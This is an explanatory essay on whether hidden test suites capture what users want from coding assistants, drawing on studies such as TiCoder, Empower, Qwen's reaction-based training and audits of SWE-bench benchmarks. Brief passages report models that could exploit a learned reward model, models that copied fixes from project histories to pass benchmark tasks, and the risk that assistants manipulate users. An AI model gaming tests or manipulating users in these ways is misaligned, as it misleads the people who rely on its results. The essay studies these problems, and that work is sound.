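| Keep the order | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Sort | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The products add up to 0.34, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The assistant is now more confident about keeping the order, even though the test cannot distinguish the two programs. The information comes from the tests the user could have written but didn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of inference to ordinary conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are.

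The test also changes when the assistant should ask a question. In the earlier assistance game, asking about the order was worthwhile if it reduced the reward by less than 0.3. After this test, the limit falls to about 0.18.

The same rule can allow for mistakes in the tests. Suppose the user's test expects `[3, 1]` for `[3, 1, 3]`, and that 30% of users who want the original order would write this test, while 2% of those who want sorting would write it by accident. The probability that the user wants the original order then rises to 0.21/0.216, or about 0.97. Some doubt remains because the test might be wrong, which would be impossible if the tests were themselves the goal.

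### Doubt that remains after reading every test

The two positions differ most clearly in practice when no test covers a question. If the user's tests check only the list that `dedupe` returns, an assistant that can read all of them still has to decide whether the function may alter the original list.

Under the hidden-test model, anyone who has read all the tests knows the user's goal. If no test checks whether a function alters the original list, a function that alters it passes and is therefore acceptable. If the tests are only evidence of the goal, whether the function is acceptable depends on how likely the user was to test for the alteration. Suppose 60% of users would object to it, and 5% of those users would write a test for it, compared with 1% of the others. The absence of a test then lowers the probability of an objection only from 0.60 to 0.59, so the assistant should return a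 new list or ask the user.

All these percentages are invented, and an assistant would need realistic ones. If the percentages in the table were swapped, so that 20% of order-keepers and 40% of sorters wrote only the uninformative test, the same evidence would lower the probability that the user wants to keep the order to 0.54. So this approach, like the assistance game, depends on a good model of the user.

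It is also hard to compute. Finding *Z̃*(*w*) means working out how a robot would behave under every reward function Alice could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate it. The approach also assumes that there is a settled goal. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, explicitly assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward.

### TiCoder

An assistant can rely less on guesses about how people write tests if it proposes the tests and asks the user about them. TiCoder, which researchers at Microsoft first described in 2022, was an early system of this kind. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, set out its steps:

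1. The user describes a function in words and gives its name and inputs.
2. A language model writes many candidate programs and candidate tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
4. It ranks the tests by how evenly they divide the programs, and shows the user the highest-ranked one.
5. The user answers "pass" if the test matches their intent, "fail" if it doesn't, or "undefined" if the function isn't meant to handle that input. In one version, the user can also correct the expected output.
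6. After "pass", TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. After "fail", it discards the programs that pass it. After "undefined", it discards nothing.
7. TiCoder repeats steps 4 to 6 until it reaches a limit or runs out of tests. It then shows the remaining programs, along with the tests that the user approved.

The score for ranking a test *t* is

$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}$$

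where *G*⁺ contains the remaining programs that pass the test and *G*⁻ those that fail it. If no program belongs to either group, the score is zero. Suppose six of ten candidates for `dedupe` keep the order and four sort. A test on `[3, 1, 3]` scores 4/6, while a test on `[1, 1, 2]` scores 0 because every program passes it. An even split is best because TiCoder can then discard half the programs whichever way the user answers.

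Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers, most of them from academia. In each task, participants had to find the one correct program among five candidates. They succeeded 40% of the time when the assistant only listed the candidates, and 84% of the time when it first asked them to mark two tests as pass or fail. They also reported less mental effort, and the time they took did not differ significantly.

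Participants who had to supply the expected output themselves succeeded 64% of the time, not significantly more often than with the plain list. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Every participant correctly approved a test expecting 0 for `[1, 2, 4, 6]`, but half of them wrote 3 when the assistant asked for the output instead.

How the assistant asked the question therefore affected the answer, which is a good reason to treat answers as evidence. TiCoder treats them as final, so if a user wrongly rejects a test, it discards every correct program. An assistant that used Bayes' rule would only lower those programs' probability.

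Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger evaluation, replacing the user with a reference program that always gave the right answer. On MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, one pass-or-fail answer raised GPT-4's success rate from 67% to 82%. Putting all the benchmark's tests in the prompt instead raised it to 81%. One well-chosen question therefore helped about as much as the whole suite, although TiCoder had the advantage of choosing among 100 programs.

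TiCoder was built when assistants mostly completed short pieces of code. Lahiri (2026), one of its developers, notes in *Intent Formalization* that generating many candidate programs takes a lot of computation when the code is long or a task involves several functions.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

A test that TiCoder proposes becomes evidence of the user's intent when the user answers. Coding agents often write and run tests without asking anyone, and those tests reflect the agent's interpretation of the request. If an agent assumes that "remove the duplicates" means keeping the original order, it will write the same tests whether the user wants that order or sorted output. *P*(tests | intent) is then the same for both intents, so by Bayes' rule the tests don't change the probability of either.

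Sion and April make a similar argument about correctness. When an agent writes code and tests from the same misreading of a specification, the two agree with each other and are both wrong. Their experiment found a different problem. The agent built three small services from detailed specifications, and its code passed the hidden tests every time, but its own tests were incomplete. The researchers had also made faulty versions of the services, with 46 faults in all, and the agent's tests detected 85% of them on average. The same model, starting without the earlier conversation, wrote tests that detected 95%.

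The fresh model first had to write tests from the specification alone. In 91% of runs, writing the tests raised at least one question that the specification didn't answer. These questions may be more useful than the tests for finding out what the user wants, provided someone asks the user.

Coding agents often write tests that check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests by five agents. In 80.2% of the changes, the added lines contained only weak checks, such as whether a result exists, or no explicit check at all. This figure may exaggerate the problem, since some files may already have contained better checks. Among newly created files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Even a strong check, such as a comparison with an exact value, may test for the wrong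 value.

Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, used the same collection of pull requests but found a more favourable result. They analysed complete Python files and classified each assertion separately. About 85% of the agents' assertions were strong, compared with 88% of human-written ones. The agents' tests also covered about twice as many kinds of unusual input, such as empty lists. The two studies may well be compatible, because an agent can write mostly strong assertions and still make many changes that add none.

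Agents also use test files to see what their code does. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied agents working on SWE-bench Verified. In all five models that wrote enough test files to compare, statements that printed a value outnumbered assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 such statements and 5 assertions per task. A printed value can help an agent find a bug, but it doesn't show what the user expected.

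The researchers then asked two models to write more tests and two others to write fewer. Neither instruction changed the number of issues solved by a statistically significant amount. GPT-5.2 solved 359 of 500 issues with or without the request for more tests, although 27 of the issues it solved with the request were ones it had failed without it, and it failed 27 others it had solved. These totals count issues whose hidden tests passed, so they don't show whether the agents understood their users any better.

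### Specifications that cover every input

Lahiri uses "intent formalization" to mean turning an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. One example is a request to remove duplicates, which here means removing every value that appears more than once, as in HumanEval's `remove_duplicates`, so that `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` becomes `[1, 3, 4]`. A single test can rule out a program that keeps one copy of each value, but more general specifications can cover inputs that no test includes.

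| Specification | What a computer can check |
|---|---|
| Tests | The program's behaviour on chosen inputs |
| Assertions in the code | Every execution, as it happens |
| Contracts in a language such as Dafny | All possible inputs, by mathematical proof |
| A complete description in a specialized language | The computer generates correct code from the description |

For this request, Lahiri gives a postcondition, a rule that the output must satisfy for every input. Every value in the result must occur exactly once in the original list, and every value that occurs exactly once in the original list must be in the result. This avoids the problem of a finite test suite, but the rule is still incomplete. For `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, it allows both `[4, 3, 1]` and `[1, 1, 3, 4]`, because it doesn't fix the order or forbid repeats.

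Experts can miss gaps in a specification. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the values two arrays share. It required every value in the result to occur in both arrays and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

Lahiri proposes checking specifications against tests in two ways. A specification is sound with respect to a suite if it accepts every correct pair of input and output in the suite. Its completeness is the share of pairs it rejects when the correct output is replaced with a wrong one. The specification for common values is sound but has poor completeness, because it accepts outputs with values missing. Both measures depend on having correct tests. Lahiri therefore concludes that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right, and calls validating specifications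 the central bottleneck.

Language models can still write useful specifications. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in large Java projects.

### A reference program instead of a list

Supporters of the hidden-test model can reply to the finite-suite argument by saying that the hidden information need not be a finite set of tests. Laidlaw and colleagues define the hidden part of the game, θ, as "any information that encodes the shared goal", and mention test cases only as an example. So θ could be a reference program that gives the right output for every input, or a generator of unlimited tests. In their larger evaluation, Fakhoury and colleagues assumed that the reference program exactly represented the user's intent.

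This answers the finite-suite argument in principle. The program with a special case for `[8, 5, 8]` differs from the reference program, so it doesn't meet the goal even if nobody tests that list. A grader can still run only finitely many tests, but they now sample the behavior that the goal requires, and a wrong program can pass them only by luck. A reference program can also settle whether the original list should change, if the grader compares the list before and after the call.

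It also brings the two positions closer together. In an assistance game, writing a visible test is one of the user's actions, and the user's policy gives the probability that someone with goal θ would write it. This probability is *P*(tests | intent) in Bayes' rule, with θ as the intent. The assistant can therefore treat visible tests as evidence of θ and still be unsure about θ after reading them all.

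But a reference program fixes details that most users don't care about. It has to return the values in one particular order, so a grader that requires identical output would produce false rejects for Peters's programmer. Similarly, the specification in Sion and April's study didn't say whether passwords could contain characters that the computer could not encode. The reference program happened to accept them. Some of the fresh model's tests then required programs to accept them too, and the researchers' check counted those tests as valid because the reference program passed them.

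A generator can avoid this by checking output against a rule that allows any order, but whoever writes the rule has to know that the order doesn't matter. The user is the obvious person to ask but may not have considered every case the rule must cover. For example, given a list of lists, a reference program will either return a result or stop with an error. If the user has no view on such lists, that outcome reflects a choice by the program's author.

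## The case that programmers settle their goal as they work

On a third view of hidden tests, it is normal for a user to have no preference yet about how the program should handle lists of lists. People often start with part of a goal and settle the rest by trying a version of the program and reacting to what it does. No hidden suite, however good its author, can encode the whole goal at the start, because the user hasn't settled all of it yet.

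Software engineers reached this view decades before coding assistants existed. Brooks (1987) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that the hardest part of building a software system is deciding exactly what to build. Clients usually don't know which questions need answers, and they struggle to imagine from a description how a system will behave. He concluded that clients cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it, even with an engineer's help.

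Brooks's remedy was to build a prototype, an early version that performs the main functions and usually ignores invalid input and exceptional cases. A prototype of `dedupe` would show the user what happens to the order of the list, but it might not show what happens in exceptional cases such as lists of lists.

*A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) describes users who can't say what they want but promise, "I'll know it when I see it". A good approach for them is to deliver a small working system early and use their experience with it to decide what to add. Projects that instead wrote elaborate specifications of poorly understood screens produced large amounts of unusable code. But Boehm thought that full specifications in advance worked best for compilers and secure operating systems. The argument that goals are unsettled is therefore stronger for some programs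 than for others, and a small function such as `dedupe` leaves less to discover than a new screen does.

### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmer's understanding, not the code. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person with a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is written as it is, and how best to change the program to meet a new need.

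Naur thought that nobody could write this theory down in full. It depends on seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and such resemblances, like those between faces or tunes, cannot be reduced to rules. On this view, specifications and other documents are secondary, and a test suite would be too.

Naur describes a group of programmers who wanted to extend another group's compiler. They had the full program text, the documentation and written discussions of the design. Even so, several of their main proposals made no use of facilities that the documentation described at length, and would have ruined the design with patches. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's advice, and after about ten years their additions had made its original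 structure useless.

This story could mean that programmers settle their goal as they work, or only that some of what they know is impossible to write down. They can know such things from the start, in which case tests are poor evidence of a goal that already exists. Naur also observed that using a program gives people ideas for further things it should do. Those wishes are new, so they better support the view that goals take shape during the work.

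*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) disputes Naur's claim about documents. It argues that well-written natural language can convey a program's theory, and introduces a programming language built on that idea. But if people come to understand a program mainly by writing it, they may understand it less when an agent writes it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), in which participants built a program with AI help and then extended it, found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding.

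### Why a wish is missing from the request

Hidden tests can represent some unsaid wishes better than others. *Unknown knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) describes knowledge that customers have but don't pass on. Some keep it back for their own advantage, while others don't realize it matters, can't put it into words or don't know they have it. *Requirements elicitation* (Sutcliffe and Sawyer, 2013), a review of techniques such as interviews, scenarios and prototypes, likewise sorts requirements by how well people know them.

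The hidden-test model fits a user who knows what they want but hasn't said it. Someone who types "remove the duplicates from this list" may already want to keep the original order. A test expecting `[3, 1]` for `[3, 1, 3]` fully captures that preference, and the assistant only has to find out what it is.

Other users have never considered a detail but could answer at once if someone asked. Suppose another part of the user's program still needs the original list. The user hasn't wondered whether `dedupe` may alter it, but would certainly object if it did. A test can record this too:

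```python
original = [3, 1, 3]
dedupe(original)
assert original == [3, 1, 3]
```

To represent a programmer who settles their goal while working, the hidden test suite has to cover the answers they would give to the assistant's questions as well as the wishes they already have. The model can be extended to include these answers, although Fakhoury and colleagues' study showed that they can depend on how the assistant asks.

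The model fails when the user has no view until they see a result. Suppose a program removes duplicates from a list, and the input is `[[1, 2], [2, 1]]`. The user may have no opinion on whether the two inner lists are duplicates. Whether the program keeps both or only one, the same user may find the result reasonable and write more code that relies on it.

A test that required one particular result from the start would reject a program that this user would have accepted. A test that allowed both results would be right at first, but wrong once the user's other code depended on one of them. The right test therefore depends on what the assistant delivered. In the assistance game, by contrast, the goal θ is fixed before the assistant acts.

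Some evidence suggests that people's standards change in this way. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports "criteria drift" among people grading language model outputs, meaning that their criteria depended on the outputs they had seen. The paper compares this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover students' common mistakes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people added and refined criteria after reviewing outputs, but questions whether this was genuine drift or a response to features of those particular outputs. The evidence is indirect for programmers, since grading outputs differs somewhat from asking for a program.

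The Qwen Team makes a similar point about coding in *The Verification Horizon*, writing that people often can't state their full expectations "until a counterexample exposes an omission". That leaves open whether the expectation existed before the counterexample. A user who sees `dedupe` crash on a list of lists would make the same complaint whether they had wanted it to handle nested lists all along or only began to want that after the crash.

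Some tools are designed to help programmers settle their goals earlier. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) presents a system organized around explicit decisions, which programmers can discover and check against the code. An earlier tool, Pail, presented design questions and pointed out the model's unstated decisions, but its users struggled with the amount of information. Programmers also write down their plans without special tools. In the 11,579 recorded sessions that *Programming by Chat* (2026) analysed, 6.85% of messages involved documentation, often files of plans, requirements or progress.

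### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

If a programmer hasn't settled on a goal, an assistant could help without guessing one. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. They did this because programmers often accept a large block of suggested code and then have to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. An assistant can also prevent this by asking questions, but that interrupts the programmer.

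Their method, called Empower, relies on a quantity known as empowerment, which measures how much influence someone's actions have on what happens later. The standard definition is

$$\max_{p(a^n \mid s_t)} I(a^n;\, s_{t+n} \mid s_t)$$

Here *s*ₜ is the current state, *a*ⁿ is a series of *n* actions, and *s*ₜ₊ₙ is the state after them. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. A programmer would have zero empowerment if their program turned out the same whatever they typed.

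This is hard to compute for text, so Ellis and colleagues use a simpler version that takes the programmer's habits as given and looks only at their next token, a word or fragment of a word:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\le\; H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

The code so far is ℓ₁:ₙ, the programmer's next token is ℓᴴₙ₊₁ and the later text is ℓ⁺. The entropy *H* measures how unpredictable the next token is. The inequality means that the programmer has little influence when the text is predictable, so they lose little if the assistant writes it.

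The training examples come from finished programs, without ratings or test results:

1. Choose a program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model calculate how likely the program's actual continuation is, given only the code before the cut.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose likelihood is above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation when it sees the code before the cut.

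In symbols, the length of the continuation is

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

where π̂ is the language model's probability and η sets the threshold at 2 to the power −η.

Suppose the cut comes just before the last line of `dedupe`. The model assigns probability 0.98 to `return`, then 0.7 to `result`, which keeps the original order, and 0.3 to `sorted(result)`. With η = 0.32, the likelihood must stay above about 0.80. Adding `result` would reduce it to 0.69, so the example ends after `return` and leaves the order to the programmer. With η = 4, the threshold is only about 0.06, so the example would include whichever of the two the program contains. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 with simulated programmers and 4 with real ones.

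Some choices, such as a variable's name, can be hard to predict but make no difference to the user. The method can't distinguish these from important choices, because it measures the upper limit in the inequality and not the influence itself. It can also miss choices that matter. If 95% of programs kept the original order, the model would probably assign that ending a high probability, and the assistant would keep writing without stopping at the decision, even for a user who wanted sorted output. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate rough but say that it works well in practice.

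### How well Empower worked

The training set contained solutions to 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. A language model wrote these solutions, which served as the "human" text, and the researchers did not remove programs that failed their tests.

In the evaluation, another model played a programmer solving 554 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. In each of up to 50 rounds, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test. The baseline is the best of several alternatives, including the untrained assistant and assistants trained to write a fixed number of tokens.

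| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in all six comparisons, although the lead of two percentage points for Qwen3-8B is within the margin of error. The rules of the simulation probably helped Empower, because the simulated programmer could not change code it had already written, so an assistant that decided too much too soon did lasting damage. A real programmer could go back and edit, as someone with an unsettled goal normally would.

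Eighteen people then tried an assistant trained with Empower and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person spent 25 minutes on a Python problem alone and 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order. 78% said they would most enjoy using Empower, a statistically significant preference. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.9. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. Some of the preference may therefore be for an assistant that interrupts less, regardless of how it determines where to end a suggestion.

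Although Empower doesn't train on tests, its evaluation depends on them. The main measure in the simulation was the share of programs that passed, and a second measure reduced the score for each correct program according to how much the programmer had to read and write:

$$0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} \,+\, 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}$$

A correct program that required the user to read 500 tokens and write 200 would score 0.86. This score discounts success on hidden tests for the user's time, which makes it close to the reward in the assistance game.

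The participants' problems also came with test cases and complete rules. One was to write a program that simulates a player walking on a grid with lava squares, and the rules specified what to print after every move. People solving it had to decide how to write the program but had little to decide about what it should do. The results show that people like an assistant that leaves choices to them, but not that it helps them work out what they want.

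### Learning from users' reactions

Another way to train a coding assistant without a hidden suite is to let users judge its work as it happens. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at its own company used an assistant for their daily work. The team considered training a model to predict users' judgments, but argued that this model would be a fixed, incomplete substitute for users' varied wishes, and that the assistant would learn to exploit it. Instead, the team trained the assistant directly on users' reactions.

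Few users give an assistant a score, but their next message often shows what they thought of its last response. "No, revert it" clearly rejects the response, rephrasing the same requirement rejects it less directly, and moving on to a new requirement suggests approval. A language model labelled each response as positive, neutral or negative from the user's reply. It had to quote the words that supported its label and choose neutral when the signal was unclear.

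After the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users seldom praise work that succeeds, because they just continue. Of the negative labels, 56.6% concerned errors in carrying out the task and 21.1% misunderstandings.

The labelling model also recorded whether each reaction was fair. If the assistant followed its instructions correctly and the user still rejected the result, the model labelled the reaction negative and "unreasonable". Someone who asks for the original order, sees it and decides sorted output would be better could receive this label, even though Brooks expected every client to do this.

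The team compared three ways of training on the labelled sessions. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate every response equally. A weighted version multiplies the influence of positive responses by 1.2 and that of negative ones by 0.8. The third method, Span-KTO, makes positive responses more likely and negative ones less likely. It scores each stretch of text *S* that has a single positive or negative label by comparing the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π₀:

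$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \Big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here *x* is the preceding context and the *y* terms are the tokens of the response. Training pushes *r* above its running average for positive stretches and below it for negative ones. The model imitates neutral text in the ordinary way.

Giving rejected responses no weight lowered the average score on three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 37.2%, whereas giving them a weight of 0.8 raised it to 44.4%. A response that a user rejects may still contain many sensible steps, such as finding the right file.

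Span-KTO performed best on all five of the team's benchmarks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the success rate from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on Aone-bench, an internal software engineering benchmark. On OctoBench, which measures how well agents follow the instructions of the software they run in, it scored 67.4%, barely ahead of the weighted version's 67.0%. A language model that reviewed the failed attempts on SWE-bench Verified rated Span-KTO 26.5% higher for communication and 34.5% higher for avoiding wasted effort.

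Users' reactions therefore contain information that helps a model pass tests those users never wrote. But three of the five benchmarks are versions of SWE-bench, where each goal is fixed and no user takes part, so the gains don't show that the model became better at working with someone whose goal is still forming. Reactions also don't reflect faults that the user hasn't noticed, and if the user moves on to the next requirement, the labelling model may count that as approval.

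### Can a hidden goal change?

Defenders of the hidden-test model can argue that when a user's goal seems to change, the user is discovering more of a goal they already had. The test suite θ is fixed from the start, but the user knows only part of it and learns the rest by seeing results. This gives the assistant a reason to show an early version, because the user's reaction reveals more of θ to both of them. The argument works well if the user would have reached the same conclusion whatever the assistant showed them, such as that the program shouldn't crash on their own data.

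It works less well for `[[1, 2], [2, 1]]`, where the user's view depends on which result they saw first. Defenders could make θ a rule that gives a different suite for each course the conversation might take. The definition of an assistance game allows this, but such a rule is no longer a set of tests that anyone could write. It would also reward the assistant for steering the user toward whatever goal is easiest to satisfy. When they argue against training on human preferences, Ellis and colleagues note that values can change over time and that optimizing them can lead to manipulation.

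A more practical reply is that training needs some fixed target. Empower has one too, since it applies the same formula to every user. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games in which empowerment stands in for the user's real reward. The Qwen Team's reactions were also fixed once the sessions ended. Lahiri adds that developers now accept much generated code with little or no review, and argues that formal specifications are then the only way to check it against their intent on a large scale. Developers who don't look at the results can't use them to settle their goals.

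The need for a fixed target doesn't show that users have one. A developer could turn what a user accepted at the end of a real session into tests and train new assistants on them. These tests would be right for the user who always wanted the original order, but for the user with `[[1, 2], [2, 1]]`, they would record a view formed in response to the old assistant's program. A new assistant that delivered the other result would fail the tests, even though the same user would have accepted that result if they had seen it first.

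## Do hidden tests accept right programs and reject wrong ones?

If hidden tests captured the user's goal, a program would pass them exactly when it satisfied the request. Several teams have checked how often this is true on SWE-bench and its successors, either by comparing the tests with the requests or by re-examining programs that passed or failed. Their results apply to real test suites, not to the ideal suite in the hidden-test model.

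### The 2024 screening of SWE-bench

In 2024, OpenAI asked 93 Python developers to examine 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how unfair the tests were. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an underspecified issue and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. These and other faults disqualified 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI admitted that using the harshest label probably removed some good tasks.

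One of the faulty tasks came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function accepted a setting called `copy` and then ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required the function to warn, in exact words, that the setting was deprecated. An agent could reasonably have made the setting work instead. Even an agent that chose to add a warning had no way to find the wording, because the project's developers agreed on it while discussing the fix, after the user had posted the issue.

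### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the subset left after the screening. OpenAI's o3 model had not solved these tasks consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

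| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce implementation details that the issue doesn't state | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

An example of an unstated detail comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and includes a program for drawing class diagrams. A user wanted the diagrams to show the types that programmers had written in their code. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the issue never mentions. If an agent's code draws the right diagrams but uses a different function name, the test file stops with an import error before checking any diagrams.

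Even a behavioural test has to call the code by name. The user usually supplies that name when requesting a single function, but in a large project it often belongs to an internal part of the fix that the user will never see.

The audit's example of unrequested functionality comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form *x*ⁿ = *a* (mod *p*), and a user reported that it missed the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

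Better suites could fix both tasks, as a defender of the hidden-test model could again argue. The sympy task needs only the tests for one issue, and a better pylint test would run the diagram program and check its output. But someone first has to notice the problem by comparing the tests with the request, which the 2024 screening had already tried to do.

The percentages in the table amount to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If the reviewers judged correctly, this is a minimum, because they didn't examine the other 362 tasks. It is well above the 5–10% error rate that *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, had estimated earlier. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those tasks.

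GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework the task involved. It passed because it had information about what Django's developers did later, which wouldn't have helped a user with the same request for a different project.

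### Why METR found fewer wrongful rejections

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got a much lower figure. For its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed patches by AI agents, including 31 that had failed the tests. Those 31 patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected valid patches on only one of those issues (3.7%).

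OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a task's tests would reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches. If an agent's patch is wrong, reviewing it won't reveal that the tests would also reject a correct one. The maintainers also applied a higher standard than correctness, since they would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

Suppose that 40% of METR's 27 issues had unfair tests. This is lower than OpenAI's 59.4% because METR included older models, which fail more of the fair tasks. Suppose also that half of the failing patches on the unfair tasks were correct, and that maintainers would merge half of those. The expected share of issues with a wrongly rejected patch is then

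$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

or 2.7 of the 27. By chance alone, METR would find one or none about 23% of the time. The two results are therefore compatible, although these percentages are guesses. METR's sample is simply too small to say much, as the 95% confidence interval for one issue in 27 runs from 0.1% to 19%. It also included no issues from pylint or sympy.

METR used the check to justify counting every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. The low figure is relevant for that purpose, but it doesn't show that the tests were fair.

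### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, sometimes including the names the tests would use. People also checked that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results. These steps should have prevented faults like the one in the pylint task.

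They did not catch everything. In February 2026, Scale AI announced on the *SWE-Bench Pro* project page that it had removed some outdated tests, such as ones that required the year to be 2025, and others it had never meant to include.

Later in 2026 came the audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each one several times and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. The problems were mainly of four types:

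- Overly strict tests enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete solutions can pass.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The task description specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

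OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, explaining that the people who write the tests in a pull request, often after a long conversation between contributors, are checking one particular change and not defining what any acceptable solution must do.

By the time of the audit, the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The best agent therefore passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so the agent passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, as the engineers counted, it passed at least 105.

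Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, because they make a task easier. The agents and researcher named this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%, or about 69. Even if the top-scoring agent passed all of them, at least 26 passes on the lower count, or 36 on the higher, must have come from tasks with some other fault. An agent can sometimes guess an unstated detail from the conventions of the surrounding code, or find the original solution. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

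Another company, Datacurve, had published its own audit in May 2026 to accompany a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each of SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

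Datacurve had an interest in this result, and its judge may have made mistakes. But if DeepSWE's figures are roughly right, careful authors can write suites that closely match the requests, which supports the defender's reply that a bad suite only needs replacing.

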